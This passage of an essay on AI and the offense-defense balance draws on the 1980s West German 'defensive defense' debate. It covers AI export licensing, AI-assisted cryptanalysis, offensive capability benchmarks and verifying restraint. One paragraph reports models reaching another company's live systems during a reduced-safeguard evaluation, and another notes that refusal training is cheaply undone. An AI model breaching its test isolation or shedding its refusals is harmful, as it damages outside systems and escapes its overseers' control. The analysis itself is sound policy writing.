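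Attackers often work through computers in third countries, so stopping an attack at its source can mean entering an ally's network. In 2016 American officials argued over whether to tell allied governments before Cyber Command deleted Islamic State propaganda, some of which was reportedly on servers in their countries. Bonn could refuse to let tanks cross a border that everyone could see, but a government today may learn of a cyber operation on its soil only afterward.

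Defender-first access creates a different dependence. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones and therefore withdrew both models worldwide, suddenly cutting off companies and public agencies in allied countries. Officials in Bonn had worried that an American president might not use nuclear weapons to defend West Germany. A country that relies on American AI to find its software flaws also has to worry about American licensing decisions, and it may have only days to adjust to one.

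Woodward and Rogoyski do not think most countries can train models that keep up with the leaders. They recommend negotiating guaranteed access, running models on domestic computers, keeping open models as a fallback, pooling resources with neighbors and maintaining basic security. *Certifying Ghosts* reports that a smaller model, which a company could run itself, matched a leading model's defensive results. But in 2026 the leading models were much better at finding new flaws. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent.

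### Research that serves both sides

SAS could choose a static missile launcher over a tank, but a laboratory cannot always separate defensive research from offensive research as easily. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results about lattice cryptography that unreleased versions of Claude had helped to find. Lattice cryptography protects data with geometric problems that cryptographers expect to be hard even for quantum computers. Two current American encryption standards rely on it (Otto 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*).

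One of the results was an attack showing that if the standards were scaled up in a certain way, their security against a quantum computer would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. Other results strengthened the theoretical case for a different family of lattice systems, which use less regular structures. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by an independent group of cryptographers, the attack does not come close to breaking the standards in use. It would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer, and nobody has built one that could attempt even a tiny fraction of that many. But the group expected others to improve the attack soon.

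A rule against offensive research would have prevented this work and left defenders worse off, because they now know which family of systems looks safer and can move toward it before anyone has a practical attack. The defensive value came from how Anthropic handled the result, which it shared with several of the cryptographers two weeks before publication. Earlier in 2026, a researcher working with Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Anthropic told the scheme's designers in June and published the attack in July. A practical attack on a system already in wide use would have been much harder to handle, because replacing encryption takes years and a spy can store messages now and decode them later.

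The cryptographers' advice would have been familiar to SAS. They recommended combining schemes based on different mathematics, making each one easy to replace, and approving more designs even if this somewhat reduced efficiency. They also asked laboratories to report which systems had resisted attack and how hard the laboratories had tried to break them, since a failed attack is evidence of strength only if the attempt was serious.

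Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had thought the test environment was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who removed the safeguards and failed to isolate the test, and reject the idea that the models had gone rogue. In a crisis between two governments, the victim of such an accident might not be able to tell it from an attack.

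### A lead that looks like a threat

Infantry in bunkers could make one side safer without alarming the other, but a general-purpose AI model does not work this way. According to Mosk, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to find flaws, and the ability came from better reasoning about code. The same ability helps whoever has the model to attack, so in the terms of the 1980s debate, the model is more like a tank than a bunker.

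The way an owner uses an AI system can still reassure others. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, its Chinese customers are safer too, provided they install the patch. NATO had no comparable way to strengthen East Germany's defenses while building its own. But Glasswing excluded Chinese and Russian firms, which weakens the reassurance because their own software did not get the same attention. Mosk sees this as an asymmetry between countries, and the Chinese government might see it as the beginning of an American advantage.

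*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that if that fear grows, rivals might start a war to keep the United States from gaining an overwhelming lead in AI, even if they are wrong to think such a lead is possible. The paper therefore looks for ways Washington could show that it would not use a lead to threaten other countries' survival, and it identifies two main obstacles. Breaking a promise might do a country serious harm today but little harm once AI has made it far stronger, and a government with good intentions may change its mind or lose office. Afheldt's proposed army would have avoided both problems because it lacked the means to invade, whoever governed in Bonn.

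A state could try to build a similar incapacity into its AI, but others would find it hard to check. After 1990 inspectors could count tanks under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. To trust a state's restraint in AI, Patell and Guest write, rivals would have to believe that its known systems could not or would not help with an attack, and that it had no secret ones. Checking the known systems is difficult because companies and governments want to protect their methods, and because anyone who holds a model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. Ruling out secret systems might require outsiders to track large amounts of computing power across a whole country. Even a harmless system could help build a dangerous successor.

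Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields," an idea that Drexler put forward in 1987, when the West German debate was at its height. These are weapons with built-in limits that prevent them from striking first, for example by firing only in response to an attack. Defensive defense had a very similar aim, although SAS relied on its tanks' need for fuel and information from the web rather than on a lock. A shield would have to recognize an attack correctly even though its owner would have a reason to fake one and its enemy would have a reason to disguise one. Patell and Guest think a limit on where a weapon works would be more reliable, because the weapon would only have to determine its own location. Shields would also have to make up a large part of the arsenal, since a country with a thousand locked missiles and a hundred ordinary ones would not reassure anybody. Conetta and Knight made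 the same point about infantry belts with a tank army behind them.

Drexler's more recent *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* argues that asking whether a technology favors defense is misleading, because it assumes that both sides build attack and defense on a similar scale. He thinks that if AI makes production fast and cheap enough, rival powers could agree to deploy so many defenses that existing offensive weapons no longer matter, and could verify one another as they did so. He asks governments to have plans ready for when the risks of racing become obvious, not to change course now.

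*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a strong advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one, because a moderate attack advantage means they need large arsenals to keep the peace and fight large wars when it fails. By this reasoning, a program like Drexler's that stalled halfway could leave both sides worse off than before, with each holding defenses that the other could not yet trust.
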